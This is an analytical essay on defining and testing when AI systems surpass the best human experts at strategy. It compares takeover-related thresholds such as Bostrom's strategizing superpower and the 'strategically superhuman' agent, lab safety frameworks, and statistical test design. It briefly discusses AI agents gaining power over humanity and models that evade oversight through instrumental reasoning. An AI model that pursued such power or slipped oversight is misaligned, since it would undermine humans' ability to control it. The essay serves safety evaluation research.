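# Defining when AI systems exceed the best human experts at strategy

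## What does it mean to exceed the best humans at strategy?

Strategy means choosing a course of action toward a goal when the result depends on uncertain events and on what others do. Generals, chief executives and heads of government do this for a living, and people bidding at an auction do it too. Computers overtook people at some strategic games long ago. Felin and Holweg (2024) open *Theory Is All You Need* by granting that machines now easily beat humans at chess, which was a key yardstick of AI for decades. Strategy outside games is harder to judge. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind modern chatbots, can draft a merger plan or a negotiating brief, but there is no agreed way to show that one of them does it better than the best human teams. This matters to people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, because a system that out-plans every human institution could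 be very hard to stop. It also matters to companies deciding whether to take a machine's advice.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that should change a judgement or trigger an action once a system reaches it. Several AI laboratories publish such thresholds for dangerous abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Someone still has to decide which benchmark score matters and why.

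### Four activities under one name

Researchers who test language models use the phrase "strategic reasoning" fairly narrowly. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses it to mean choosing the best course of action by predicting and adapting to what others do. *TMGBench* (2024), a benchmark made of games, uses nearly the same definition and adds that strategic reasoning differs from other kinds, such as common-sense reasoning, because the situation keeps changing and nobody can be certain what an adversary will do.

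Two formulas in *K-Level Reasoning* (2024), which proposes a way of getting language models to anticipate other players, make the difference exact. Write $a_i$ for an action open to player $i$, $E^t$ for the environment in round $t$, and $U_i$ for the player's payoff. A player who ignores everyone else picks the action with the highest expected payoff given the environment alone:

$$a_i^{t,1} = \arg\max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}[U_i(E^t, a_i)]$$

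A player who reasons at level $k$ first predicts what the others will do if they reason one level less deeply. Call that prediction $p_{k-1}$. The player's choice is then

$$\arg\max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}[U_i(E^t, a_i, p_{k-1})]$$

Skill at strategy is always relative to the opponents, as a parlour game shows. Everyone in a large group names a number between 0 and 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick around 50, the best pick is about 33. If the others have worked that out and pick 33, the best pick is about 22, and so on down to 0, where nobody could gain by changing their number. Yet a player who picks 0 when everyone else picks 33 loses, because the target is about 22 and 33 is closer to it.

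The formulas start from a known list of actions and a known payoff for each. Outside games, people have to find these out first and act on the answer afterwards. Strategy in the everyday sense therefore covers four activities: analysing a situation, forecasting, choosing a plan, and carrying it out against opponents who react. An advertising auction, one of the business cases in *TMGBench*, involves all four. The bidder works out which audiences buy her product and what it cost to reach them last month. She forecasts what her rivals will bid next week. She chooses a plan, perhaps to avoid the crowded audiences and spend where competition is lower. Then her rivals notice, follow her into the cheaper audiences and drive up the price, and she has to change her plan after spending half her budget.

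A system could be very good at one of these and poor at another. *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Lee, 2024) suggests that engineering and strategic ability may arrive at different times. In a comment on the post, Seth Herd expects any such gap to be short, because a mind without a biological brain's limits should surpass people in every domain fairly quickly.

Felin and Holweg distinguish forecasting from choosing. They reject the view, which they attribute to many scholars, that AI should replace humans in strategic decisions because humans are biased and can process only so much information. They argue that prediction works from existing data, whereas a person with a theory of what causes what can intervene in the world, run a directed experiment and produce new data. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, reaches a related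 conclusion about language models. It separates the strategic tasks they do reliably from those that are a poor fit for a machine built to detect and reproduce frequent patterns in text. Both arguments depend heavily on how the systems work internally. They are a good reason to test the choice of plans separately from forecasting, but I would not call them proof of a permanent limit. An AI agent that designed and ran its own experiments would overcome much of Felin and Holweg's objection, though only its results could show how well it did this work.

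### The strategically superhuman agent

Ben Weinstein-Raun considers the four activities together. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, he asks when humanity should count as having "lost the game" to AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by acting on their own. He proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". On his account, humanity loses on the day someone creates such an agent without either giving it goals compatible with human interests or correctly modelling and enforcing limits on what it can do. Nothing dramatic need happen that day, but people would have little control over what happens afterwards.

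Among humans, he writes, the relevant skills belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They vary with the setting, but at present they include at least:

- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, and above all predicting individual people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and the building of coalitions;
- robust planning and the gathering of resources over years, with the ability to adjust as things change.

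He complains that the more familiar milestones are deliberately neutral about which abilities matter. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most mental work, and "superintelligence" one that far surpasses them. Under many definitions, a system could fall short of AGI because it cannot physically solve a Rubik's Cube, yet be just as dangerous, since it could pay or persuade a person to do it. A system better than every human at everything would also be better at strategy, but it would have many irrelevant abilities too, some of which may be harder for AI to acquire than strategy. Anyone who waits for such a system may therefore wait too long.

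He also doesn't assume that strategic skill automatically follows from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a fast loop. Those systems would have to learn about humans with almost no live interaction during training. He thinks it implausible that this would limit them permanently, but he doesn't rule it out.

Weinstein-Raun himself concedes that the new milestone is just as vague as the old ones. He wants to make it more precise, and claims only that it gets closer to the heart of the problem.

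Joseph Carlsmith had already set a similar bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He says an AI system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as business, military and political strategy. Weinstein-Raun's bar is higher in one respect, because he compares the agent with groups, and a good team of analysts, lawyers and negotiators can do things that its best member cannot.

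### Bostrom's strategizing superpower

An older version of the idea appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: strategizing, intelligence amplification, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysis in pursuit of distant goals. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) largely repeats this description. A system with the strategizing superpower could achieve such goals even against intelligent opposition.

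Bostrom lists tasks because he distrusts general scores. If someone established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might have little more than a set of special-purpose tricks for intelligence tests.

Bostrom's strategizing is narrower than Weinstein-Raun's strategic action, which includes persuasion and gathering resources; Bostrom treats those as parts of other superpowers. Their thresholds also differ. Bostrom measures strategizing against other agents, such as strategic rivals. He reserves the test of substantially exceeding the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, although *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, applies it to every superpower. He adds that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. But several agents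 could be strategically superhuman at once in Weinstein-Raun's sense, since each only has to beat the best human groups.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a much more intelligent system would necessarily have more power to get its way. Large increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no such gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to a person with a person's relation to a mouse, but Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

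A related doubt came up in discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. If extra information-processing power still improved strategy at the human level, people with unusual amounts of it should have a distinct advantage as chief executives and leaders, and they don't seem to. This is only an impression, and differences between people may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. Still, the doubt is a reason to test strategic results directly instead of inferring them from intelligence.

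### Money, access and a moving bar

The comments under Weinstein-Raun's post contain two objections that any such definition has to meet. Ozzie Gooen, who set out his hopes for AI strategists in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025), imagined making a small agent on his laptop with neither of the two safeguards. He gives it little money and it achieves little, which surely doesn't mean that humanity has lost.

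Weinstein-Raun replied that his definition concerns action in a real situation, so skill at strategic reasoning alone does not meet it. An agent sealed inside a simulated world, unable to affect anything outside, has no strategic power, however clever it is. The laptop agent counts only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen was not fully persuaded. He thought that even the most strategically capable human groups are not all that powerful without large resources, but he agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage.

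The reply saves the definition, but if resources are part of the ability, an agent can cross the threshold because somebody opens a bank account for it, with no change to the model. A laboratory that tests a model before release would be measuring only part of what the definition covers and would have to guess at the rest.

Another commenter objected that people will have AI tools too. If the best human groups get stronger with every new tool, the threshold rises as fast as the agents improve, and AI might become arbitrarily powerful without ever crossing it. Weinstein-Raun accepted a moving threshold because human strategic capacity changes anyway. For example, the invention of crowdfunding let people coordinate in ways they previously could not. The commenter replied that the obvious solution, in that case, is to keep people ahead of the machines.

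Weinstein-Raun accepts that this is possible in principle but does not put his main hope in it because of "strategy-stealing", the idea that a player can copy whatever strategy works for an opponent. Most tools that strengthen people would also be available to AI agents. The exceptions he gives are brain–computer interfaces and "superbabies", children made more capable by genetic technology, because an AI agent cannot use either.

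Strategy-stealing bears on whether people can stay ahead, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the threshold as an alarm. If the human standard rises with technology, the world can change enormously without any agent crossing the threshold. One fix is to compare the agent with the best human teams of a fixed year, equipped with that year's tools. An agent can cross that threshold, but doing so no longer shows that it would beat the people it actually faces. Because the two versions answer different questions, it seems better to state both than to use one term without saying which version is meant.

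### The four parts of a threshold

Both disputes depend on something the definition leaves unspecified. A testable threshold has to state the activity, the human reference (the person, team or percentile of people the system is compared with), the conditions (including time, tools, information and resources), and the decision rule (the amount and kind of evidence that counts as showing that a system has or has not passed). Weinstein-Raun's definition names a very broad activity and a human reference with no date. It takes the conditions to be whatever the agent happens to have, and it gives no decision rule.

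Suppose an AI advises a company's board. The activity is recommending whether to buy a particular rival firm, and the human reference is the company's own directors, working together. Both sides get the same file and two days, and the directors may not use AI. Over 40 such cases, retired chief executives read each pair of recommendations without knowing who wrote which, and pick the better one. The AI passes if it wins so often that, were the two sides equally good, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning at least that many cases. It wins 26 of the 40, which has a chance of about 4%, so it passes.

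If the decision rule were tightened from 5% to 1%, the adviser would need 28 wins, and its 26 would no longer be enough. Those 26 wins wouldn't show that the directors are better either, so a complete rule also has to specify what to conclude from results in between. The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. Judges who read memos may reward good prose. A rule based on profits five years later would come closer to what the board cares about, but it would be slow and the result would depend heavily on luck.

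Suppose the original rule stays the same, but the best acquisitions team at a leading investment bank replaces the directors, and the adviser now wins 17 of 40. The adviser is better than the directors but has not been shown to be better than the best humans. A press release could mention only the first fact and still be truthful.

Whether the adviser passes also depends on the conditions the directors work under. If the same directors had three weeks, permission to telephone the rival firm's customers, and an AI assistant of their own, the same adviser's wins might drop to 19, which would no longer be enough to pass.

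Finally, the activity could change from recommending the purchase to carrying it out. The adviser would then have to bargain with owners who want a higher price, respond to a competing bidder, and keep the firm's engineers from leaving once the news is out. The 40 memos don't show whether the adviser can do any of this, so a board that handed over the negotiation because of 26 good recommendations would be relying on an untested ability.

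## How do existing frameworks set thresholds against human experts?

Existing frameworks mostly set thresholds for general ability, which includes strategy, rather than for strategy alone. The best-known scale is in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, which divides the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and beyond into levels. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a tool for forecasting AI progress, includes the milestones Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

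The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a definition of AGI that the institute wrote for a survey. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ranks AI agents by numerical scores and puts superintelligence at level AAI-5. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the bluntest wording. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI).

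| Threshold | Activity | Human reference | Conditions | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI, Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every individual human | Left to a future benchmark | A very high share of tasks, with no number |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working for 10 years | Humans have the technology of 2010; the AI takes a tenth of the time or less | "Reliably outperforms", with no test |
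| Automated Coder, AI Futures Project | All coding at a leading AI company | The company's human coders, without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | The AI alone is as productive as the humans alone |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Could automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
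| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Every mainly non-physical occupation | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | On sale, at no more than 5 times the cost of human labour | Better on 90% of tasks, as judged by most of a panel |
| AAI-5, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Every group of tasks in a fixed set | Teams of experts, or the best automated systems | Same tasks, equipment and price limits for both sides | A statistically significant lead, plus continuing self-improvement |
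| ASI, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity | "Superhuman", with no group named | None | None for the ability itself |

### Better than whom?

Morris and colleagues rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle at that level. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th, which the paper called "Virtuoso" before its 2025 revision. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing leaves out people who cannot read English.

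The Exceptional level, set at the 99th percentile, is some way short of "better than the best". If 5,000 people negotiate mergers for a living, about 50 of them are at or above that level, and a company planning a large merger will try to hire one of those 50. Morris and colleagues' examples of narrow systems show the same gap. They place Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, at Exceptional and Stockfish, a much stronger modern program, at Superhuman, though they call these placements approximate.

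Even their Superhuman level compares the machine with individuals. Genewein and colleagues instead compare it with a very large group, about the size of a whole research field or a big corporation. They also address the problem that better technology raises the human standard. In the extreme case, humans could always match ASI by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues therefore give the humans ten years but only the technology and textbooks of 2010.

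This definition handles the moving bar about as well as any has, but nobody can run the comparison. Producing one human result on one problem would take well over 100,000 years of expert work, and the experts would have to forget everything invented since 2010. Genewein and colleagues describe the group's performance as what people could "hypothetically" achieve, and say they want a rough characterisation, not a sharp definition. They also considered defining ASI as a system that does equally well with and without human help. That would be easier to test, at least in principle, but they thought it could set the bar much higher, since people may be able to add something to a very strong AI for a long time.

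*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI systems against a "well-educated adult", with 100% meaning AGI. Most well-educated adults have never commanded an army or run a company, so a full score would not be evidence of exceptional skill at strategy.

### How strategy can drop out of a general threshold

A threshold that covers nearly all tasks still allows exceptions, and strategy could be one of them. The short definition of TED-AI, for example, is a system that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project specifies that, given the resources and preparation time in the table, the system could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

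Chief executives and senior military officers hold far fewer than 5% of jobs, and few of those jobs are remote. An AI system could therefore meet the 95% condition without being able to do their jobs. The concrete version also doesn't specify how well the system has to do each job. Replacing an average marketing manager is easier than outperforming the best one, so a system could satisfy the concrete version without meeting the short definition.

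The Forecasting Research Institute closes part of this gap by requiring success in every mainly non-physical occupation, which would include chief executives. But the system has to be better at only 90% of the economically useful tasks in each occupation. If a chief executive's work consists of 50 such tasks, the system could fall short on five, including choosing which markets to enter and which rival to buy. Counting tasks gives a decision that determines the company's future the same weight as preparing a quarterly presentation.

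The wording of a threshold also changes as people reuse it. A footnote to the institute's own post describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses Automated Coder and TED-AI as the start and end of a mathematical model of AI progress. It describes TED-AI as surpassing human scientists in every domain, whereas the AI Futures Project requires only that it be at least as good as top experts, but at all kinds of cognitive tasks. The change has little effect on Gan's model, which needs only two fixed points, but someone using the same label to decide when to halt a training run would need to know which wording applied.

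No test exists for the institute's AGI, so the threshold counts as reached when more than half of the institute's panel of experts and forecasters agree that it has been. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, 2050 as the most likely midpoint for the date. A vote gives forecasters a question with a definite answer. But the panel's judgement can only be as good as its evidence, so a majority might recognise a new ability years late or announce it too early.

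### The size of a lead and confidence in it

"Better than the best" can mean slightly better or overwhelmingly better. The AI Futures Project tries to measure the distance. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is as far beyond the top human researcher as a fixed multiple of the gap between that person and the median one. Let $p$ be the share of human researchers whom someone outperforms, and convert it into standard deviations from the median, written $s$, using the normal bell curve. The condition is

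$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The median score is zero, so the AI has to reach three times the top researcher's score. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, that person scores about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI must score about 9.3 above it. On the bell curve, roughly one person in 100 billion billion would score that high.

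No real population contains such a person, so the AI Futures Project suggests imagining researchers drawn from parallel Earths. Its definition of ASI also doubles a gap, this time the one between the best human and the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. To keep small professions from distorting the result, it defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. The formula makes "far better" clear to someone building a forecasting model, but it is much less useful to a tester, because there is no obvious way to tell from a set of business plans whether their author is at 9 standard deviations or 6.

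*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* goes about it from the other side, with a rule about confidence. For each family of related tasks, take the agent's average score, $q_A$, and the expert team's, $q_H$. Divide the difference by its standard error, which is the spread of the task-by-task differences (their standard deviation, $d$) divided by the square root of the number of tasks, $n$:

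$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{d/\sqrt{n}}$$

The agent counts as superhuman in that family if $m$ reaches a chosen value, for example 2.

Suppose the family consists of 25 negotiations, each marked out of 100. The agent leads by 4 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8. The standard error is 1.6, so $m$ is 2.5 and the agent passes. With only 9 negotiations and the same lead, $m$ falls to 1.5 and the agent fails. With 1,024 negotiations, a lead of half a point would be enough, because the standard error shrinks to 0.25. A pass therefore means that the agent is probably better, but perhaps by too little to matter. A good threshold for strategy would specify both a minimum lead and how sure the testers must be of it.

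AAI-5 also requires the agent to keep improving itself and to score near the maximum on coordination and on working with the physical world, so an agent could not reach AAI-5 through brilliant planning alone.

### Comparing with humans or naming an effect

All the thresholds discussed so far that have a usable human reference are met when a machine does better than certain people. Another kind is met when a specified change happens in the world. A laboratory might act when AI doubles the speed of its research, or when a model would give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, whether or not it outperforms an expert at anything.

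A system can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. An AI tutor that knows less than a professional virologist could still make an incompetent attacker competent, which would cross an effect-based threshold without any superhuman ability. Conversely, a system that planned better than any general might change nothing if it had no money and nobody followed its advice, as with Gooen's agent on a laptop.

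The coding milestones have moved from comparing AI with the best individual engineer towards comparing it with a company's entire coding staff. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* had to do coding tasks at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer. The later milestone, Automated Coder, drops the 30-fold speed requirement. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described it as an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. One of the project's forecasters linked this milestone to a coding speed-up of about 20 times.

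An AI's effect on work is hard to measure, even though it sounds more objective than a contest against experts. The AI Futures Project reports that a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the typical answer was a four-fold speed-up, which the AI Futures Project suspects is exaggerated. If a company had promised to act when coding speed doubled, only the survey result would have met that threshold.

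An AI system's effects also depend on factors outside the system. Faster coding speeds up AI research less and less as computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. This is a bigger problem for strategy because opponents react. An AI adviser might win a company three contracts before competitors hire their own advisers and none afterwards, without getting worse at the work.

The draft treaty takes the effect-based approach to its extreme, defining ASI as an AI with cognitive performance so far beyond human that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who also work at MIRI, use human-relative terms in a companion proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

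The treaty's definition is the closest of all these to a threshold for strategy. It covers planning and execution against opponents who would resist as hard as they could, and it doesn't require unrelated abilities. It resembles Weinstein-Raun's definition of a strategically superhuman agent, except that the system must be able to defeat everyone rather than just outperform the best groups. Inspectors couldn't confirm that a system had met the treaty's definition without letting the disaster happen, so the treaty regulates the amount of computing used in training, which they can check.

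### What the laboratories' safety frameworks cover

AI laboratories publish safety frameworks that list the abilities at which they would add safeguards or stop. Anthropic released an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, around the time Morris and colleagues proposed their levels. Anthropic modelled the policy's tiers on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

Existing frameworks set thresholds both by comparing AI systems with humans and by measuring effects such as faster AI progress. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had two thresholds for AI research. A system would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. The higher one applied if AI progress sped up enough to fit two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to early 2024, into one year. In the April 2025 version of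 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, either kind of criterion is enough for Critical, the highest level of AI self-improvement. A superhuman research agent would qualify, and so would producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if the company kept up that pace for several months.

Frameworks have treated persuasion less consistently. OpenAI tracked it in the first version of its framework, published in December 2023, and one level compared a model with people able to change opinion across a whole country. The 2025 version removed persuasion from the tracked categories and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no threshold for persuasion.

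None of these versions had a threshold for strategic planning in general. The closest was OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. This requires strategy against defenders who fight back, but only in one field. Google DeepMind also had exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", meant to identify a model that understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control.

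Leaving strategy out of a framework can be defended if the framework's list of harms is complete. Planning contributes to harm through something else, such as a weapon or a hacked network, so a laboratory that tests for those harms directly might learn little from also testing planning. But a model that was extraordinarily good at assembling coalitions, buying up companies or playing two governments against each other might not fit any of the listed categories. Manipulation is probably the closest, but plenty of successful strategy involves offering people deals they are right to accept.

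### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling a threshold in requires evidence that a system has reached it, and ruling it out requires evidence that the system has not. Often there isn't enough evidence to do either.

Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned serious help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed this threshold, but could not clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. It switched on the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

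Morris and colleagues describe an easy way to rule out AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This works because their definition of AGI requires breadth. Using the same test to rule out superhuman strategy would be dangerous, since a system can fail at many ordinary tasks and still run an excellent campaign against a rival.

A system can also fail because of how people use it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work. Similarly, a model may do poorly on a strategy test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. A weak result is reassuring only if there is evidence that skilled people tried hard to get a better one.

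The draft treaty does not require proof of either case. If someone develops AI above its limits without permission from the proposed international agency, the treaty presumes that they are trying to build ASI. In their version, Scher and colleagues argue for caution because nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and a limit set too high could be disastrous.

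To see how cautious a rule should be, consider 40 blind comparisons between an AI system and the best available human team, like those in the boardroom example. If the two are equally good, the system has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. Suppose a system good enough to worry about would have a 70% chance. A false alarm occurs when a system that is only as good as the team passes, and a miss occurs when a better system fails.

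| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of achievement: 26 wins or more | 4% | 19% |
| Safety trigger: 21 wins or more | 44% | 0.6% |

The stricter rule suits a company that wants to announce a superhuman strategist, because the company would rarely make the claim falsely. As a safety trigger, though, it would miss nearly one in five dangerous systems. The looser rule would almost never miss one, but it would stop close to half of the systems that are only as good as the team.

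Whether the strict or the loose rule is better depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Suppose one system in ten is truly better than the team and the other nine are equal to it. If a miss does 50 times as much damage as a false alarm, the average damage per system tested equals that of about 1.0 false alarms under the strict rule and about 0.4 under the loose one. If both errors are equally bad, the averages are about 0.06 under the strict rule and 0.39 under the loose one, so the strict rule is better.

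A system that wins 23 of the 40 comparisons would set off the safety trigger, but its developer should not publicly call it superhuman on that evidence. The developer should restrict access and run more comparisons.

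## Who are the best humans, and how is their level measured?

Comparing an AI system with the best available human team requires finding that team, which is easy in chess. Serious players have an Elo rating, which measures playing strength. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, so someone rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points. Because the ratings are based on many games against other rated players, they can be used to compare even two people who have never played each other, and anyone looking for the best human player will end up with the same few names.

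There is no rating for how well someone runs a company, a war or a negotiation. A chief executive may make three or four large acquisitions in a career and learn whether each one succeeded only years later, after interest rates, competitors and much of the staff have changed. Careers are also hard to compare. A general may inherit a well-supplied army or one already in retreat, and an ambassador may get credit for a treaty that both governments already wanted.

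Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe chess ratings as a rare case of a standardised measure of skill. In most of the professions that Klein's colleagues study, researchers find the experts by asking other members of the profession. For example, a fire captain counts as an expert if her colleagues say a fire would not have spread so far had she been there. Peer judgement can separate very good captains from mediocre ones, but it doesn't show how far the best is ahead of the second best.

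### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and what happens next. People must also be able to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A neonatal nurse's work meets both conditions, because infections give early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock picker's work fails the first, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions that researchers can specify.

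Insufficient feedback is often a bigger problem in strategy than low validity. Kahneman and Klein put warfare in the same class as poker, where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. But professional poker players play thousands of hands, while most generals command in very few wars. Generals may therefore differ greatly in skill without having records long enough to show it.

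Experts do worse at long-range political forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts for 20 years and, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, analysed more than 82,000 of their predictions. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor forecasting in their own field made them more accurate.

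Kahneman and Klein blame the environment and call long-term forecasting "simply impossible". Later evidence makes forecasting in general look less hopeless. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that his later "superforecasting" project, which the US intelligence community sponsored, suggested ways to spot and cultivate talent that earlier work had missed. Job titles and confidence are poor guides to that talent, so a tester who wants the best human forecasters should pick them by their recorded accuracy.

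Skill also varies within a single job. A review by James Shanteau, discussed by Kahneman and Klein, found real expertise among test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Likewise, a chief executive who negotiates superbly may be ordinary at predicting markets, so a test of several strategic activities may need a different set of people for each.

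Where validity is low, an AI system may not need much skill to beat the experts. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professional judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were better in 63 studies, the professionals were better in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that simple algorithms also outperformed Tetlock's experts. An AI system that forecasts better than a panel of ambassadors may therefore be no better than a simple formula, so it makes sense to test the formula as well.

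### The best of three and the best of ten thousand

Even with a good test, whether an AI is "better than the best human tested" depends on how many humans took it. In 2015, researchers announced the first image-recognition model to surpass human-level performance. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts, the human error rate of 5.1% came from one person, who had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. With the dog categories left out, the best human labeller's error fell below 1.3%.

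The effect of numbers is easy to calculate if skill follows a bell curve. Measure skill in standard deviations from the average of some population, and draw $n$ people from it at random. The expected skill of the best is

$$E_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of people below $z$. The formula averages the levels $z$ that the best person might have, weighting each by the chance that one of the $n$ people is at that level and the rest are below it.

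| People tested | Expected skill of the best (standard deviations above average) | Share of the population above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.006% |

In a profession of 10,000 people, a system that only matches the expected best of three would have about 2,000 people ahead of it. Small samples also vary widely. In one out of every eight groups of three, everyone is below the median.

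In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and used the best attempt on each task as the expert baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched that baseline with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

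If each expert took one task, the baseline for each task was the best of three experts on average. The pool was strong and included people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but about a fifth of it would probably beat such a baseline. If 24 suitable people attempted every task, the best of them would be expected to score about 1.95 standard deviations above the pool's average, and the model's lead would probably shrink. That would have required 192 runs, which would have cost about $1.75 million at the reported average of $9,123 per human run.

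Who is in the human comparison group matters as much as how many people it contains. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models with 346 managers and three trained investors in a tournament to predict how much money new ventures would raise. By the same arithmetic, the best manager should be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average manager, and the best investor only 0.85 above the average investor. Which of the two is the better forecaster depends on how far apart the group averages are, which the formula doesn't give.

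*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a much wider pool. It would test a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education and report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the top human score, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Their sample suits general mental ability but, like the well-educated adults in *A Definition of AGI*, it doesn't show how good exceptional strategists are.

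The bell curve is an assumption, and it matters most at the extremes, where data are scarcest. If a few negotiators are far better than the curve predicts, the table understates how good the best of 10,000 would be.

### How much of a top score is luck?

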